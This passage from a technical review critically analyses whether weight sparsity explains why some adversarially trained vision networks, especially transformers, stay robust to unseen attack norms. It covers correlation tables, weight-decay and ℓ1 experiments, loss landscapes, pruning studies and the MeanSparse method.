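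Outliers matter just as much in a large network. If ten million weights followed a bell curve, the largest would typically be a little over five standard deviations from zero, and the ratio would be about 0.04. ResNet's ratio of 0.15 would need a largest weight about 19 standard deviations from zero, and ViT's 0.65 would need one about 93 away. Real weights don't follow a single bell curve, partly because layers differ in scale, so a high ratio may just mean that one layer has much larger weights than the others.

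Two networks can compute the same function but have different ratios. Many layers feed into a normalisation layer, which rescales its input to a standard size, so multiplying all the weights of a layer that feeds into one by 100 has almost no effect on the network's output. But if that layer now contains the network's largest weight, the threshold rises for every layer, and the ratio can rise sharply.

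Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio doesn't count zero weights, and they also judge sparsity by the shape of each network's weight histogram. They describe PVTv2 and CoAtNet, the two most robust networks, as the sparsest because their histograms are narrow and peak near zero. But PVTv2 (0.63) and CoAtNet (0.41) are less sparse than ViT by the ratio. The two measures can disagree because a network whose weights are all small also has a low threshold. Choosing between them case by case makes the sparsity explanation hard to test, so the comparison below uses only the ratio.

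### Sparsity and worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table lists the 19 adversarially trained networks with a published ratio. Swin is missing because Liu and colleagues give its ratio as "nan", which means undefined. CPVT and CCT are transformers with some convolution.

| Network | Contains attention | Sparsity ratio | Worst-case accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoTNet | Yes | 0.77 | 23.15 |
| ViTAE | Yes | 0.74 | 28.13 |
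| CPVT | Yes | 0.67 | 28.47 |
| ViT | Yes | 0.65 | 29.24 |
| PVTv2 | Yes | 0.63 | 33.54 |
| CoAtNet | Yes | 0.41 | 32.17 |
| MobileViT | Yes | 0.40 | 24.41 |
| CCT | Yes | 0.32 | 26.82 |
| PoolFormer | No | 0.29 | 27.36 |
| LeViT | Yes | 0.28 | 25.04 |
| MLP-Mixer | No | 0.22 | 27.42 |
| CvT | Yes | 0.21 | 8.76 |
| CeiT | Yes | 0.20 | 14.35 |
| ResNet | No | 0.15 | 14.32 |
| PreActResNet | No | 0.14 | 15.11 |
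| DenseNet | No | 0.13 | 19.48 |
| VGG | No | 0.12 | 25.32 |
| ResNeXt | No | 0.12 | 12.18 |
| WideResNet | No | 0.11 | 20.88 |

Liu and colleagues point out that CeiT and CvT, the transformers that generalise worst, are also much less sparse than most of the others. They don't calculate a correlation, but one follows from the table. Rank the networks by each measure, take the difference $d$ between each network's two ranks, and use

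$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

BoTNet, for example, ranks first for sparsity and 12th for worst-case accuracy, so its $d^2$ is 121. These values sum to 388.5 over all 19 networks, which gives a fairly strong rank correlation of about 0.66. Dropping BoTNet would raise it to 0.75.

The six purely convolutional networks have ratios of 0.15 or less, and the other 13 have ratios of 0.20 or more. Any property that separates the two groups would therefore correlate with worst-case accuracy. Labelling each network as convolutional or not, without measuring its weights, gives a rank correlation of 0.54.

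Sparsity is a weaker predictor within the groups. The correlation falls to 0.49 among the 13 other networks, and to 0.17 among the 11 with a ratio of at least 0.22, though leaving out BoTNet raises that last figure to 0.56. Among the six convolutional networks the correlation is negative, about −0.46, but their ratios are too close together for this to mean much.

Some comparisons between models are hard to explain if sparsity is the main cause. BoTNet's ratio is more than six times VGG's, but its worst-case accuracy is lower. MLP-Mixer, CvT and CeiT have almost the same ratio, yet MLP-Mixer's worst-case accuracy is 13 points higher than CeiT's and almost 19 points higher than CvT's.

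Underfitting could also contribute to the overall correlation, because networks with higher ratios tend to have lower clean accuracy (rank correlation −0.45). The published ratios cover only CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet networks, so they can't show whether WideResNet's sparsity changed on Imagenette when better training removed most of its robustness to ℓ1 attacks.

### Sparsity by layer type

Liu and colleagues plotted the weights of an adversarially trained CoAtNet by layer type to find out where the sparsity comes from. The weights that produce queries, keys and values in the attention layers were the sparsest, and the convolution weights were the least sparse.

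This supports their claim that attention makes weights sparser, at least for CoAtNet. BoTNet, a ResNet with attention in its last stage, also supports the claim, since its ratio is five times ResNet's. But attention doesn't guarantee a high ratio. LeViT, CvT and CeiT all use attention, yet their ratios are lower than that of PoolFormer, which doesn't use it.

The difference between layer types may also come from weight initialization. Initial weights are commonly smaller in layers where each output has more inputs, to keep the size of the output steady. Each output of a 3×3 depthwise convolution has only nine inputs, while each element of a query or key typically has hundreds. The query and key weights could therefore be closer to zero from the start. Comparing the weights before and after training would test this, but the published histograms show only trained networks.

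Liu and colleagues don't give ratios for the four CoAtNets they trained with different numbers of attention stages, so we can't compare the change in sparsity with the 2.7-point difference in worst-case accuracy.

### Changing sparsity during training

To test whether sparsity affects robustness, it is better to vary the sparsity of one architecture than to correlate sparsity with robustness across architectures, which also differ in other ways.

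To make the weights sparser, Liu and colleagues added an ℓ1 penalty on them while adversarially training ResNet on CIFAR-10. They tried seven penalty strengths from 0.000001 to 0.001. The best strength raised worst-case accuracy by about two percentage points from 14.32%, roughly a tenth of the 19-point gap between ResNet and PVTv2. Switching ResNet to TRADES, with no ℓ1 penalty, had raised it by more than seven points.

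Stronger penalties lowered clean accuracy, and the results were very sensitive to the penalty's strength. Liu and colleagues inferred that building sparsity into the architecture, for instance with attention layers, would work better than adding a penalty. The results could also mean that sparsity has only a small effect. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the penalty raised ResNet's ratio, so it's unclear whether the regularised network was nearly as sparse as a transformer.

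For PVTv2 and CoAtNet, they tried to reduce sparsity instead, by turning off weight decay.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ (AutoAttack) | ℓ2 (PGD) | ℓ1 (PGD) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | 75.99 | 38.18 | 35.77 | 46.14 | 33.54 |
| PVTv2, no weight decay | 76.95 | 36.74 | 35.03 | 45.63 | 33.01 |
| CoAtNet | 77.73 | 39.85 | 33.80 | 42.30 | 32.17 |
| CoAtNet, no weight decay | 75.58 | 37.80 | 31.63 | 39.80 | 30.18 |

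Worst-case accuracy fell by 0.5 points for PVTv2 and 2.0 for CoAtNet. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with their view that sparser networks generalise better. The direction fits, but the changes are small, and both networks also lost accuracy under the attack used in training. PVTv2 lost more under ℓ∞ AutoAttack (1.4 points) than under either unseen attack, and CoAtNet lost between 2.0 and 2.5 points in every norm. Weight decay seems to have made both networks slightly more robust in general, without making robustness transfer noticeably better to unseen attacks.

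Liu and colleagues also give no ratios for the networks without weight decay, so it is uncertain how much this experiment changed sparsity. AdamW's weight decay shrinks every weight by the same proportion, which by itself leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio rises only if training restores the large weights while the small ones keep shrinking. An ℓ1 penalty produces sparse weights more directly, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on ResNet.

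### The ratios on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues found that ViT and ResNet differ much less in sparsity when trained on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, ViT's ratio was 0.95 and ResNet's was 0.92, compared with 0.65 and 0.15 on CIFAR-10. They suggest that a larger and more varied dataset makes weights sparser. In their theorem, more training images also tighten the bound on test error. They conclude that both networks generalise better with more data, which would explain why ViT's advantage shrinks.

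Consistent with that account, ViT's lead in worst-case accuracy fell from 14.9 points to 4.7 as the difference in sparsity fell from 0.50 to 0.03. But this is only one pair of networks on each dataset, and other things changed besides the number of images. The ImageNet networks trained at half the attack radius, on much larger images with 100 times as many classes, and the ImageNet ResNet was the deeper ResNet-101. Any of these could affect the size of the largest weight and therefore the ratio.

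Both ImageNet networks also appear undertrained, so the narrower gap in worst-case accuracy may have little to do with sparsity. If the better-trained ResNet-101 that scored only 6.56% under ℓ1 attack also has a sparsity ratio around 0.9, a high ratio is not enough for robustness to transfer. The weights of several adversarially trained ImageNet ResNets are public, so this would be easy to test without new training.

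Liu and colleagues speculate that training on more data makes the weights sparser. Training one architecture on ImageNet subsets of different sizes, with everything else fixed, would test this.

### Loss landscapes

Liu and colleagues also looked at whether the flatness of the loss landscape might explain generalisation. To draw a landscape, they moved a trained network's weights in two directions and recorded the loss at each point. When the weights change a little, the loss stays low in a flat landscape but rises quickly in a sharp one. They used filter normalisation, which scales each change to the size of the weights it applies to, so that large weights alone don't make the landscape look flat.

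After ordinary training, PVTv2 had a sharper landscape than ResNet. Adversarial training made ResNet's landscape sharper and PVTv2's flatter. The network with the flatter landscape is therefore the one that is more robust to unseen attacks, but only when the landscapes are measured after adversarial training.

As an explanation for robustness, flatness has the advantage of depending less on scale than the sparsity ratio does, because it is measured with filter normalisation. But the evidence for it is weaker, since the comparison covers only two networks, which also differ in sparsity, attention, stem and clean accuracy. A flat loss landscape also does not directly imply robustness to new attacks, because flatness measures how the loss responds to changes in the weights, while attacks change the image. Measuring flatness in VGG, BoTNet and CvT would be more informative, since their sparsity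 ratios predict their robustness poorly.

Flatness and sparsity may also be connected. In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed 90% of a ResNet-18's weights and found that adversarial training gave the sparse network a flatter loss landscape than the full one. *S2AP* (2025) shows that flatness can also matter when sparsity is held constant. Its method ranks weights by score to decide which to remove, and keeps the loss flat with respect to those scores. This improved robustness by up to two percentage points over existing pruning methods, in tests that included vision transformers.

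### Removing weights

Pruning gives more control over sparsity than a penalty does, because it sets a chosen share of the weights to exactly zero. The idea that sparse networks are more robust predates the work on transformers. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) cites an earlier finding that adversarially trained networks with sparser weights tend to be more robust, but it used ℓ∞ PGD for both training and testing, so it didn't test an unseen type of attack.

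Chen and colleagues give the most detailed results on the gap in robustness between training and test images. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. Their best method, Flying Bird+, starts with a random sparse set of connections. At intervals during adversarial training, it removes the smallest weights and restores connections where the gradient is largest. It prunes more if the robustness gap keeps growing, and restores more if the network seems to be underfitting.

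In the table, "best" is the version with the highest robust accuracy on separate validation images, and "final" is the version at the end of training. Both columns give accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ PGD.

| ResNet-18 | Sparsity | Best | Final | Gap between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0% | 51.10 | 43.61 | 38.82 |
| Flying Bird+ | 80% | 51.70 | 47.51 | 23.89 |
| Flying Bird+ | 90% | 50.88 | 49.27 | 15.16 |
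| Random pruning | 90% | 47.09 | 44.97 | 15.11 |
| Smaller network with as many weights | 0% | 46.81 | 45.48 | 13.86 |

Pruning 90% of the weights narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy by almost 24 points. Final test accuracy rose by less than six points, so most of the narrowing must have come from lower training accuracy. Pruning reduced robust overfitting, but the best version of the full network was about as robust as the best pruned ones.

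The smaller network had an even narrower gap without any pruning, so having fewer weights can limit overfitting even when the connections aren't sparse. Flying Bird+ was more accurate than the smaller network, so choosing which connections to keep helps, but this benefit differs from the one Liu and colleagues attribute to attention.

These results are for the attack used in training. Chen and colleagues also tested AutoAttack, attacks transferred from other networks, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but they report no tests at a fixed ℓ1 or ℓ2 radius. The Carlini–Wagner test may come closest to testing an unseen norm, because researchers usually run that attack in ℓ2, where it looks for a small perturbation without a fixed limit. Against this attack, the best full network had 75.76% accuracy and the best network with 80% sparsity had 76.00%. Both are within about five points of clean accuracy,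 so the attack was probably too weak to reveal much.

Other pruning results disagree even about robustness under the norm used in training. In *HYDRA* (2020), robustness fell faster than clean accuracy as networks became sparser. With training attacks of radius 8/255, a network with 75% sparsity kept only 74% of the full network's robust accuracy. Heavy pruning may leave too little capacity for adversarial training. Weak testing has added to the disagreement. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024), a survey and benchmark, documents overestimated robustness in earlier pruning papers and finds that simple pruning methods often beat complicated ones.

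Tests on networks without adversarial training are less relevant, but some used more than one norm. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) tested ordinarily trained networks against two ℓ∞ attacks and two ℓ2 attacks. Sparse networks were consistently more robust to one of the attacks, the single-step FGSM. The paper used only one radius and one pruning method, so it warns against generalizing from its results. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) also found that pruned networks were more robust to FGSM and PGD. Its method removes weights that respond strongly to changes in image style, and the paper suggests that attackers may exploit the same weights. If so, robustness depends more on which weights are removed than on how many.

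Making a network sparser can also make it much less robust. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained ViT on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that pushes all the weights of a neuron towards zero together. At the strongest setting, robust accuracy fell from 38.3% to 11.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 82.9%. This kind of sparsity removes whole neurons, which differs from having many small weights spread through the network, but the result still shows that sparser transformers are not always more robust.

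### Sparse activations

Activations are the values a network computes for a particular image, whereas weights stay the same for every image. A network can have sparse activations without sparse weights. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) changed only the activations of networks that had already been adversarially trained, and tested one of them against attacks in an unseen norm.

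The method calculates the mean and standard deviation of each channel over the training images. Just before each activation function, it replaces any value within α standard deviations of its channel's mean with the mean itself, where α is an adjustable setting. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them.

The table shows accuracy under APGD for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks. The attack radius is 8/255 for ℓ∞ and about 0.5 for ℓ2.

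| α | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unchanged network) | 84.59 | 49.12 | 59.98 |
| 0.20 | 84.32 | 50.37 | 61.36 |
| 0.35 | 83.51 | 51.36 | 61.74 |

At α = 0.20, accuracy under attack improved by 1.4 points in the unseen norm and 1.3 in the trained one, so the gap between them barely changed. The experiment did not test ℓ1 attacks, against which ResNets usually do worst.

Replacing values with a constant removes their gradients, which could weaken the attacks and explain some of the gain. Amini and colleagues checked this with an attack designed to avoid perturbations that the method would block. At α = 0.20, the network scored 53.56% under this ℓ∞ attack, two percentage points more than the unchanged network. They didn't run the same check with an ℓ2 attack.

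The method also improved ℓ∞ robustness in larger ImageNet networks with and without attention. A Swin-L gained 2.6 points under AutoAttack, and a ConvNeXt-L gained up to two points under APGD but lost about one point in clean accuracy.
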